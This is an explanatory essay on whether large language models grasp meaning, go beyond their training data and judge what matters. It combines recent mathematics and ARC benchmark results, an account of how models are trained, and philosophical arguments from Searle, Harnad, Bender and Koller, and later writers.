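# What AI systems can do and what they understand: meaning, novelty and the judgement of importance

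## What is in dispute and how language models work

A large language model is a neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, trained on an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude around these models. Philosophers, computer scientists and psychologists disagree about whether the systems understand anything, whether learning from old text limits them to past ideas, and whether they can tell what matters. The disagreement persists because the systems' record is uneven. The best ones now solve well-defined problems that most experts cannot, but they do much worse at judging research ideas (see *Can models judge which research proposals matter?*).

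Mathematics shows the progress most clearly. Around 2021, according to Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, an OpenAI system scored 55% on a set of school word problems, while children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. Researchers now use far harder problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4 has 43 exceptionally difficult problems, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. When Tier 4 launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, or 6.25% according to Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction-market page. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported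 98% for the new model, which solved 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. LLM Reference, a site that collects benchmark scores, lists a run later that month in which GPT-6.1 Sol solved every one.

The earlier scores are not strictly comparable with later ones because they come from a partly faulty set, in which Epoch AI corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and dropped seven in June 2026. OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has access to part of it, which raises the suspicion that its models benefit from leaked problems. The one available comparison does not support this. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of those that Epoch AI had held back, though the numbers are too small for the gap to mean much.

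ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the rules and find the goal. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two scores for the model, because a result depends on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores its notes. With the plain harness used for every company's model, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With OpenAI's own features for carrying hidden reasoning from one move to the next, it scored 99.9%, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median person. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports 100% for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, also with OpenAI's features. ARC Prize cautions that, unlike most of life, the games have fixed rules and definite goals.

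In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with Anthropic's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he published about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language whose checker verifies every logical step. No person could read that much, but the checker passed it within a day.

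Models still fail at most of what mathematicians would like solved. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, took 68 open problems from the list that the mathematician Paul Erdős inspired and gave five AI systems $300 of computing to attempt each. GPT-6 Astra solved two, or 3%. In all these tasks, somebody else has chosen the problem and a program can mark the answer, which is not true of much intellectual work. Marcus, a long-standing critic of such systems, called the model impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) but suspected that it would do best in fields with such tasks. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that models could solve the hardest mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

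### Three claims that can be true or false separately

Sceptics about language models make three claims, often together. The meaning claim is that models do not understand the meaning of the words they process. The backward-looking claim is that a system that learns from past data can only rearrange what the past already contains. The importance claim is that a system that works by finding patterns cannot judge what matters.

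The meaning claim could be true of a system even if the backward-looking claim is false. A chess program that learns by playing against itself does not understand what a king is, yet it can find strong moves that appear in no record of human games. The reverse is also possible, as with an astronomer of 1500 who had mastered Ptolemy and understood every sentence of the theory, but still placed the Earth at the centre of the universe. The importance claim can be true on its own, as it would be of a doctoral student who understands her field and proves new theorems but needs her supervisor to tell her which ones are worth proving.

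The work on Alpöge's proof was divided in a somewhat similar way. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he steered the project towards a promising approach and Claude then made technical advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. The proof is therefore strong evidence about what a model can help to produce, but hardly any evidence about whether a model can pick a good problem, because mathematicians had agreed on the value of this one for generations.

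### How a language model is built

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, give the example of "unhappiness", which one common method splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. The network turns each number into a vector, which is a long list of values. Training adjusts these values, and they come to encode something like the token's possible meanings.

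From the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that could come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. During training, an algorithm computes a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. The penalty is about 0.22 if the model gave "be" a probability of 0.8, and about 2.3 if it gave 0.1. The algorithm then slightly changes the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole body of text.

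Good predictions need context, and the part of the network that supplies it is called attention. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe it as a weighted combination: at each layer of the network, every token's vector takes in information from other tokens, in proportion to how relevant each one is. In symbols, the update for token i is

Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, where wᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sᵢₖ)

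Here vⱼ is the information that token j can contribute, and sᵢⱼ is a score for how relevant token j is to token i. The exponentials turn the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, suppose that in the words "baseball", "the" and "bat", the scores for updating "bat" are 2 for "baseball", 0 for "the" and 1 for "bat" itself. The weights are then about 67%, 9% and 24%. Most of the information used to update the vector for "bat" comes from "baseball", and features related to animals can drop out. The network learns the rule for computing the scores, without a programmer writing it. Many such attention units work in parallel, some on grammar and others on what a pronoun refers to.

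Engineers call this stage pretraining, and it can cover trillions of words. It produces a base model, which continues any text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train the network further on example requests with good responses. They also have people rank alternative responses, and adjust the weights so that the model produces more of the kind people prefer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, stresses that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so it is not a detachable filter on top of a neutral core.

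Another kind of post-training, reinforcement learning against a checker, has contributed much to the mathematical results. The model writes many attempts at a problem, usually with long intermediate working before the answer. A program marks each attempt, and the training algorithm makes the working that led to correct answers more probable. Mathematics suits this method because answers are right or wrong and a program can often check them, whereas no comparable checker exists for a wedding plan or a research proposal. The training rewards any attempt that passes, so the attempts the model learns from need not resemble anything a person has written.

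Once training ends, the weights stay fixed. To produce text, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The more the software favours the most probable tokens, the more predictable and less varied the same model's prose becomes. Developers can also connect the model to tools. For example, in Epoch AI's set-up for FrontierMath, the model can write Python code, which software runs for up to 30 seconds, adding the printed result to the text before the model continues. This can go on for 660,000 tokens before the software forces an answer.

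The phrase "it only predicts the next word" accurately describes pretraining and the form of the output. Lin grants that even when a model runs in a loop with tools, each call to it is still a next-token prediction. But the phrase leaves out later training, which rewards other things, such as a response that people prefer or a solution that passes a checker. It also doesn't explain how the network arrives at a prediction. A model might continue "4,817 plus 2,956 equals" correctly because that sum appeared in its training text, or because its weights carry out addition. The training objective is the same in both cases, which is why Millière and Buckner consider it a fallacy to infer a system's limits from its objective.

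### Right answers, wrong reasons and unfamiliar cases

A system's performance is what it does on a test, and its competence is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. Performance is evidence of competence, but it can mislead. For example, a program that has learned to make English verbs agree with the nearest noun, instead of with the subject, will still choose the right verb form whenever the nearest noun is the subject.

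| Beginning of sentence | Correct verb | Verb from the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinet | is | is |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are |
| The key to the cabinets | is | are |
| The keys to the cabinet | are | is |

A program that matches each verb to the nearest noun, without identifying the subject, gets full marks on a test where every sentence has two singular nouns or two plural ones. Only sentences that mix singular and plural nouns reveal the shortcut. Millière and Buckner report that modern language models do well on these too, so the shortcut is not how they handle English agreement. For most abilities, nobody has a test that rules out a shortcut this clearly.

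A failed test can also mislead. Keller and Eisenmann describe a puzzle in which someone finds a bag labelled "chocolate" that is full of popcorn, and the model has to say what she believes is in it. GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, could pass puzzles of this type. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, so the person could see the popcorn, and the model got the answer wrong. Later experimenters found that many such errors went away once they spelled out in the text that a person can see what is inside a transparent bag. The model may therefore have lacked a fact about bags, and handled beliefs better than its score suggested, rather than repeating a memorised answer with no grasp of belief.

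Sceptics who accept that models do more than recite often argue that they are reliable only at interpolation, not extrapolation. In statistics, interpolation means handling cases sufficiently similar to the training examples, while extrapolation means handling cases in regions where the training data gave little or no support. For a network trained on sums of three-digit numbers, a new three-digit sum calls for interpolation and a sum of twelve-digit numbers for extrapolation. There are small-scale counterexamples to the sceptics' claim. In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, models trained only on sentences with subject and verb side by side still got agreement right when many words separated the two.

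The distinction is difficult to apply to harder cases because it depends on a measure of similarity, and people can disagree about the measure. A proof of an old conjecture is unlike anything in the training data if one compares theorems, but it may be a very long chain of familiar moves if one compares individual steps. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted by Understanding AI, said in March that mathematicians prize the Riemann Hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need new mathematics or a new link between distant areas. It is hard to say whether Alpöge's proof contains either, because no human yet fully understands it, as the Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted, according to International Business Times.

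### Four senses of "importance"

The importance claim is hard to assess until one says what "important" means, and people use the word in at least four ways.

Importance can mean relevance to a given task. A doctor about to prescribe penicillin needs to know whether the patient is allergic to it, but not her eye colour. The goal is already fixed, so the doctor only has to find the facts that bear on it.

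Importance can also mean likely impact, as when a funder asks whether a study will change what other researchers do in ten years' time. This is a forecast that only later events can confirm or refute. To avoid the wait, people often turn to expert endorsement, which is what qualified judges say now. Bloom judged importance in this sense when choosing 68 of 652 problems for their mathematical interest and difficulty. Endorsement and impact can differ greatly. For example, Gregor Mendel published his work on heredity in 1866, and biologists took little notice of it until 1900.

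Finally, a thing can matter to the judge. Maynard was "super excited" that somebody had solved the problem and found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI, so the outcome mattered to him, apart from its importance to mathematics. A model could in principle pick out relevant facts, forecast impact and match the experts' verdicts without anything mattering to it in this way. The two sides disagree, in part, about whether a judge who cares about nothing can do those other things well.

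## The view that language models handle words without meaning

Before language models existed, philosophers argued that hand-written programs handle words without meaning. Linguists later adapted the claim to networks that learn from text. Its defenders disagree about what a machine would need in order to understand words. Some say it would need the physical powers of a brain, and others say sensory contact with things, intentions, or a life shared with other speakers. A reply that refutes one argument may therefore not refute the others.

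### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one kind of story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. The program could answer that he did not eat the hamburger, though the story never says so. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle argued against the claim that such a computer literally understands the story. He used the term "strong AI" for the general view that a computer with the right program thereby has a mind.

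Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rule book in English. When Chinese symbols come in, he uses the rules to work out which symbols to hand back, identifying each one by its shape alone. Unknown to him, the people outside call the incoming symbols "questions" and his replies "answers". The rules are so good that his answers match a native speaker's. He also answers questions in English, and to the people outside both sets of answers look equally good, but he understands the English and not a word of the Chinese. He has done everything a computer would do if it ran the rules as a program, so he concludes that running the program would not give a computer understanding either.

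Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out the more general argument that Searle published in 1984:

1. Programs are purely formal. They operate on symbols by their form, or syntax.
2. Human minds have contents. Thoughts are about things, which is to say that they have semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is not sufficient for semantics.
4. Therefore, no program is by itself sufficient for a mind.

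The room is meant to support the third premise. Searle concludes only that a program alone is not enough for understanding, which is a narrower claim than people often suppose. He thinks that brains are machines and that an artificial machine with the same causal powers could understand too. He considers it an empirical question whether some other chemistry has those powers, like whether something without chlorophyll could photosynthesise.

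The most common objection, the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system. He acts as the computer's processor, and the understanding belongs to the whole system, including the rule book and his notes. Searle answers by having the man memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system is now inside him, and he still doesn't know that any of the symbols stands for a hamburger. Searle adds that one can describe the stomach as processing information. He sees no principled way to deny that the stomach understands if inputs, outputs and a program in between are enough for understanding.

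In the memorising answer, Searle assumes that he would understand Chinese if anything in his head did. The philosopher David Cole disputes this in a reply described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the people outside ask in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not give Searle's height or his breakfast. If the program also handles Korean, the Korean answers might express a third set of memories and opinions. So any mind in the room that understands Chinese would be a separate one created by the running program, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese is not evidence against its existence. Cole's reply does not establish that such a mind exists, but it does mean that Searle's failure to understand cannot establish the third premise.

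According to the robot reply, a computer shut in a room understands nothing, but one placed in a robot with a camera, arms and legs could. Searle says that anyone who adds this causal contact with the world concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough for understanding. He also denies that the contact helps. If he sat inside the robot, some of the symbols would come from the camera and others would move the legs, but he would still only be matching symbols by their shapes. The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that this rules out just one kind of connection, the kind that runs through a man with a rule book. A more direct connection between symbols and things might still give the symbols meaning.

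Critics also dispute the first premise, because a running computer is a physical process and not just a set of formal rules. David Chalmers makes this point with a parody of the argument: recipes are syntactic, syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe cannot be sufficient for making a cake. Searle would reply that the same program can run on water pipes, which he takes to understand nothing. This reply again relies on intuition about a process that nobody could carry out. A model with 100 billion weights needs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions per token. At one operation per second, the man would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token.

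Several critics think that this slowness misleads us. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland compare the room to one in which somebody waves a magnet. No visible light appears, but it would be wrong to conclude that light is not an electromagnetic wave. The psychologist Steven Pinker adds that the magnet moves far too slowly to produce waves we can see, and that Searle has slowed down thinking in the same way. Tim Maudlin, another philosopher, doubts that speed matters, since we would still understand our own languages if we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster.

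### Do language models escape the room?

Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* argues that language models have finally defeated Searle's Chinese room argument. In Searle's thought experiment, people wrote the rule book in advance, and nothing in it corresponds to what the symbols mean. A language model starts without such a book and has to build a map of how words relate. In Nonzero's example, a map with one axis for an animal's deadliness and another for its speed puts a rattlesnake at (8, 3) and a tiger at (10, 10). A real model's map has thousands of dimensions, and words with similar meanings tend to lie close together. If developers also connect the model to image recognition, it can name an apple in front of a phone's camera.

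This is a real difference from Schank's programs, but it doesn't refute Searle. His argument covers any program, whether a person wrote the rules or a training algorithm produced them. The trained weights are a fixed list of numbers, and the man in the room could do the multiplications from a printed copy. He would see 8 and 3 next to a squiggle without knowing that they stand for deadliness and speed. To conclude that the map captures meaning, one needs a further premise, such as that a word's relations to other words are part of what it means (see *The view that meaning can be learned from text*).

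Nonzero also proposes defining understanding as processing information in broadly the way human brains do when people understand. On this definition, only research into how models and brains work can show whether models understand, so Searle's thought experiment can't settle the question. Searle could reject the definition. His 1980 argument was about understanding, but in 2010 he described the room as showing that a program is not sufficient for consciousness. If understanding requires conscious experience, a model's good answers are not enough to show that it understands. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if a system used language as well as people do in every context and still didn't "really" understand, real understanding would be undetectable and would make no difference to what we use language for.

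Asking a model whether it understands words does not help settle the question. According to the encyclopedia, ChatGPT said in 2024 that it understood English words, then agreed minutes later that Searle's argument applied to it and that it lacked genuine comprehension. People have often written both kinds of statement, so a model could have learned to produce either one whether or not it is true.

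### Block's lookup table

Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) argues that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on what happens inside the system that produces it. Block imagines a machine that stores every sensible conversation that could take place in, say, an hour. Each time a judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. The machine would pass any conversational test of that length, yet it would only be looking things up, and all the intelligence in its answers would come from the people who compiled the list.

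A language model cannot be a lookup table like Block's. If there were just ten sensible choices for each next word, a conversation of 100 words could go in 10¹⁰⁰ ways, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument only needs his machine to be possible in principle, but a real model has to fit on a real computer. Millière and Buckner report that models memorise some passages word for word, but that their capacity for this is limited and they have been shown to produce text that isn't in their training data. Block's conclusion that good answers don't prove understanding still holds. But a sceptic who applies it to language models has to show that they compute their answers in the wrong way, and the fact that a lookup table would also give good answers doesn't show this.

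### A dictionary in a language you cannot read

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asks how symbols could mean something to the system that uses them, and not only to the people who read its output. He imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that is entirely in Chinese. Each character you look up is defined by other characters, so you never reach anything you understand. Someone who already speaks a language might just manage, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, because she knows what people tend to write about. Harnad then asks how anyone could learn a first language this way, as a computer that has only symbols would have to.

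Harnad's premise is that definitions can pass meaning from some words to others but cannot create it. A system must connect some basic words to things through its own ability to pick those things out with its senses. It can then learn the other words from descriptions. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can recognise the first zebra she sees if she has been told that a zebra is a horse with stripes. Harnad therefore doesn't require direct contact with everything a person can talk about, such as Napoleon or black holes.

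A language model has more information than Harnad's dictionary reader, because its training text includes words used in stories, arguments and instructions. His objection still applies if the words in that text are connected only to other words. Unlike Searle, he suggests a remedy that engineers can try, which is to give the system sensors and the ability to sort what they detect into categories. He later argued that even a robot with grounded symbols would lack the feeling of understanding.

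### The octopus test

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied this worry to language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). They define meaning as a set of pairs

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use language to achieve. For example, someone may say "It's cold in here" in order to get a window closed. The intent concerns something outside language, in this case the window, and a listener understands by working out the intent from the expression. The argument then runs as follows:

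1. Meaning is a relation between expressions and intents.
2. Text used for training contains only expressions.
3. Nobody can learn a relation from just one side of it.
4. Therefore, a system that learns only from text cannot learn meaning.

They illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and in time it can predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

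The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks how it turned out. The octopus doesn't know what rope or coconuts are and cannot build anything, but it can still reply convincingly with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to answer such messages that way. Finally, an angry bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to defend herself. Bender and Koller predict that the octopus will fail here, because useful advice requires connecting the words to bears and sticks. They also gave the bear message to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and its replies were useless.

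The prediction has not held up for later language models. Current chatbots give sensible advice in reply to the same message. This is weak evidence about the octopus itself, which had heard only two people's conversations, whereas the models were trained on a great deal of text about bears, probably on Bender and Koller's paper too, and in many cases on images. But models now solve new mathematical problems and win unfamiliar games, so it is hard to defend the general claim that they fail when no familiar reply is available.

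The four-step argument could be sound even though the prediction was wrong. Bender and Koller can say that a system gives good advice without grasping what anyone wants, but then the bear attack example no longer distinguishes a system that understands from one that doesn't. The main question becomes whether the third premise is true, since one side of a relation sometimes does carry information about the other. Bender and Koller discuss such a case. They argue that nobody could learn what Java programs do from the code alone, but they grant that published code includes tests that state what a program should return for a given input, and that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding.

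### Stochastic parrots

In 2021, Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues gave the sceptical view its best-known slogan in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* ("stochastic" means governed by chance). They described a language model as a system that stitches together pieces of language from its training text according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. Much of the paper is about other dangers, such as the energy used in training and the prejudices in the training text. They used their account of meaning to warn that people automatically look for an intention behind fluent text, and so find one in a model's output even where there is none.

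Calling a language model a parrot combines two claims, that it repeats fragments of text and that it does so without understanding. Durt (2025), in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding*, accepts the second and rejects the first. He argues that models extract patterns from the way people use language and recombine them in new ways that make sense to us. The word "parrot" obscures what most needs explaining, which is how a system without understanding could produce a sensible answer to a question nobody has asked before.

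### Sentences that nobody intended

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that the sentences language models produce have no literal meaning, however useful they are. Their first premise is that a sentence has a literal meaning on a given occasion only if its producer has certain intentions, and their second is that language models cannot have those intentions. Their conclusion differs from the claim that language models don't understand, because something without understanding can still produce meaningful text, as a photocopier does when it copies a book.

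In support of the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks it is the animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. Her listeners take her to mean the cricket bat, and on that interpretation the sentence is true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what she said was false, and they conclude that her intention determined what "bat" meant. They extend the point to all words, because sounds and marks have no meaning of their own and something has to settle which community's conventions apply. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and about footwear in Canada. The intention need not be a conscious thought, as long as Sita's concept of the animal explains why she said "bat".

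These examples show that people's intentions can determine which of a word's existing meanings in a community applies, but not that words have no meaning without such intentions. Suppose railway software assembles recorded words into the announcement "The next train is late." Nobody intended that sentence, yet passengers will call it true or false. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the railway's staff recorded the words with their ordinary English meanings and that the software preserves these, much as they say a photocopier preserves the meaning of a book. But a company that builds a chatbot also intends it to write English. If that is enough to settle which conventions apply, many of the chatbot's sentences have a literal meaning.

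Hattiangadi and Schoubye compare a chatbot's output to an ant's trail that spells an English sentence in the sand. A passer-by can read the sentence only by pretending that someone wrote it, and the two philosophers call what she finds there "ersatz meaning". When a chatbot answers a question about flying mammals with a sentence about "bats", the reader assumes the word means the animal because this makes the answer relevant and informative. The comparison is weak in that the ant's trail resembles English by accident, while the chatbot's sentence has its form because of how English speakers use those words.

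They give several reasons for the second premise. Software cuts text into tokens, which are frequent strings of characters and need not be units of meaning. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, so they doubt that anything in it marks its inputs as language. The network learns only to predict tokens. Because software picks each token partly at random, a model can give contradictory answers to the same question, whereas a person choosing between wordings usually means the same thing by all of them.

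Their most specific reason, that a model's internal state cannot determine whether "bat" means an animal or sports equipment because both have the same vector, is mistaken. The vector is the same only when the token enters the network. Attention then changes the vector to fit the surrounding words, as with "baseball" and "bat" earlier, and the changed vector affects what the model writes next. By their own account, a speaker's implicit intention is an internal representation that explains her words, and the changed vector seems to play at least part of that role.

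Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have a more general argument, that one can interpret any set of vectors in infinitely many ways. But the same is true of patterns of activity in Sita's brain, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye assume that her concepts are about bats. To conclude that the model has no such concepts, they would have to explain what makes hers about bats and show that the model lacks it.

They also ask us to imagine a community whose texts are identical to ours but mean something wildly different. Training on these texts would produce exactly the same weights, so they argue that the model responds to form and not to meaning. But such a community is difficult to imagine in detail. If its word "rain" meant bread, its writers would be telling each other that bread falls from clouds and fills rivers. To make most of their sentences true, we would also have to change the meanings of "clouds",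 "rivers" and many other words, until the texts described another world with the same structure as ours. The example therefore does not settle whether a model can learn that structure, even if text alone cannot determine which world it is about.

### Would consciousness be enough?

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that consciousness would not be enough for a language model to mean what it says. He imagines someone carefully copying Egyptian hieroglyphs that she cannot read. She is conscious and draws the signs on purpose, and an Egyptologist could read the result, but she means nothing by it. Krzanowski thinks she lacks commitment, because she has no belief about what the signs represent that could be correct or incorrect for her. He argues that language models lack commitment too, because training rewards probable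 output rather than true output.

Krzanowski answers the objection that models inherit meaning from human text by arguing that a model trained on grammatical but meaningless text would write just as fluently. This is a good reason not to infer meaning from fluency. But a model trained on nonsense could not give directions or solve a mathematical problem, and defenders of language models cite those abilities as well as fluency. His description of training also leaves out reinforcement learning with a checker that rewards correct answers. He can still ask whether a wrong answer is a mistake for the model itself, or only by the standard of the people who built the checker.

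### Images, tools and the missing context

Durt argues that language models have only co-text, the text around a word. Context in the full sense also includes the situation, the speakers' purposes and the world they share. For example, "This is a very insightful paper" can be praise or sarcasm, and a reader may not be able to tell which from the rest of the page.

His opponents point out that people also learn a lot from co-text. The computer scientist Christopher Manning says the word "shehnai" has some meaning for a person who has never seen or heard one but has been told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Durt agrees, but says the description works only because she already understands words such as "oboe", just as Harnad's reader must have learned some words without the dictionary. A child can often learn "cat" from a single example because cats, and people pointing at things,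 are already part of her world. Durt adds that people wrote the training text in real situations, so its patterns reflect those situations, which is why a model can make up for so much of the context it lacks.

Many current systems work with more than text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "language model" broadly enough to include models that process images and commands for tools. It defines an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects and uses this feedback to adapt what it does. For example, a model can write a program, run it, read the error message and correct the program. The message depends on what the program did rather than on what somebody once wrote about similar programs.

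Such systems largely meet Harnad's demand, because they can pick out an apple in a photograph and connect it with the word. Bender and Koller also accept that a system could learn meaning if its training data combined text with suitable information about the world. But Durt says sensors and motors would only give a model more co-text, because it turns everything it receives into data that it relates to other data. Searle says much the same about the robot's camera.

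This objection might also rule out human understanding, because a human brain receives only nerve impulses from the eyes. Searle and Durt therefore need another difference between a person and a robot. Searle appeals to the causal powers of the brain, but he does not say which of them produce understanding, so nobody can check whether a machine has them. Durt argues that things matter to a child before she learns to speak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke has suggested that a robot could acquire something comparable if it had layered systems for regulating its own body, which might ground emotion and meaning. A chatbot with a camera and a web browser has no body to regulate.

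## The view that meaning can be learned from text

A language model learns words from other words, so anyone who holds that its words have meaning must explain how they came to be about anything. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have given four main explanations. The first is that the words get their connection with things from the people who wrote the training text. The second compares a model's sentences to the pages of a library book, which mean something because their author meant something by them. The third is that meaning lies mostly in how concepts relate to one another, which a model can learn from text. The fourth is that the later stages of training connect the words with things by rewarding the model for getting facts right.

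### Inheriting a word's reference

A word's reference is the thing it stands for, as "Paris" stands for a city. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, compare ants that happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand with Luke, a student in a logic class who sends a friend the same sentence. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, because it was Kurt Gödel who proved the theorem.

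Luke knows of Peano only from one short article, which made the same mistake. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained such cases by a chain of use. People gave Peano his name, others picked it up from them, and the chain reached Luke.

Hilary Putnam argued similarly about ordinary nouns. Many people cannot tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "That's a beech", she is wrong, because her word refers to the trees that experts call beeches. Putnam also imagined Twin Earth, a planet whose rivers contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets would have had the same beliefs about "water", yet each group's word would have referred to the liquid on its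 own planet. Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what her words refer to.

Mandelkern and Linzen use externalism against the argument that models receive only form. The training text comes from people who used "Peano" to talk about Peano, so a model that learns the name from them might continue the chain, as Luke does. They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the world is a screen of text, which he can answer by thought. If he learned to send sensible messages, such as "Get me out of here!", most people would accept that his words refer to things he has never met. The example shows that a speaker does not need sensory contact with things to refer to them. But a sceptic can say that we count Izzy as a speaker because he is a human being who wants to get out.

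The comparison with Luke works only if the model belongs to the community of speakers, which may require an intention. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the people she got it from. A reader who likes the sound of "Peano" and gives the name to her cat has started a new chain. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention need only be implicit, since children refer to things without thinking about reference. They leave open whether a model has even an implicit intention.

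Millière and Buckner report two attempts to do without the intention that Kripke required of speakers. Steffen Koch argues that Kripke needed it only to keep new uses of a name in line with old ones, and that a model's design already does this because engineers built it to reproduce the patterns in its training text. Jessica Pepp drops the requirement for people too. She points to cases in which people refer to something involuntarily, and to children's command of language, and concludes that mechanical repetition can pass on a name's reference.

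Both replies work best for a name with a single chain behind it, but many words have several. One chain for "bat" leads back to flying mammals and another to cricket equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, who hold that models' outputs are meaningless without intentions, accept that a speaker can sometimes let someone else's use settle which meaning a word has. If Sita overhears that a bat is stuck in the window and reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window", her word "bat" means whatever it meant when the first speaker used it. But a model that composes a new sentence about bats is not reporting what any particular speaker said. Koch could answer that the surrounding text determines which chain applies, since in a paragraph about caves, the computation that produces "bat" depends mainly on what the network learned from texts about animals.

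Inheritance is less help in explaining pronouns. Hattiangadi and Schoubye give the example "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." Either woman could be wearing the glasses. If a model writes this, its "she" can't inherit a reference, because this particular "she" has no earlier use. A defender would have to find what settles the reference in the model itself, for example in which woman its next sentence describes as wearing the glasses. Inheritance therefore explains at most how names and general nouns refer, and most sentences also contain words whose reference changes with the occasion.

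### Models as libraries

The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares language models to libraries and printing presses, which pass on what people have written without adding ideas of their own. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) call this view bibliotechnism and ask whether it can explain why models' sentences have meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare", the word has what they call basic meaning, because she has beliefs and intentions. Each printed copy has derivative meaning, even if nobody intended to make it. For example, if a page of the book blows into a faulty photocopier, which duplicates it by accident, "Shakespeare" on the duplicate still refers to the poet.

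Models also write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text, and copying alone can't explain why those have meaning. Lederman and Mahowald approach the problem through simpler programs. One copies single words at random from books. Its words are meaningful, but if by luck it prints "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they judge that the sentence as a whole is not. Another program starts from that sentence and replaces the name with a different one from its texts. It might print "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false and therefore means something, although nobody had written it before. This program takes the name from one place and the structure that holds the sentence together from another.

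For a modern model, they propose that the structure comes from the intelligibility of the training text as a whole. Grammar would not be enough, because "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail" is grammatical but means nothing. Their rough test is to ask what would happen if the text were different. A model trained on gibberish would almost certainly write gibberish, so it is no accident that a model trained on intelligible text writes sentences that make sense.

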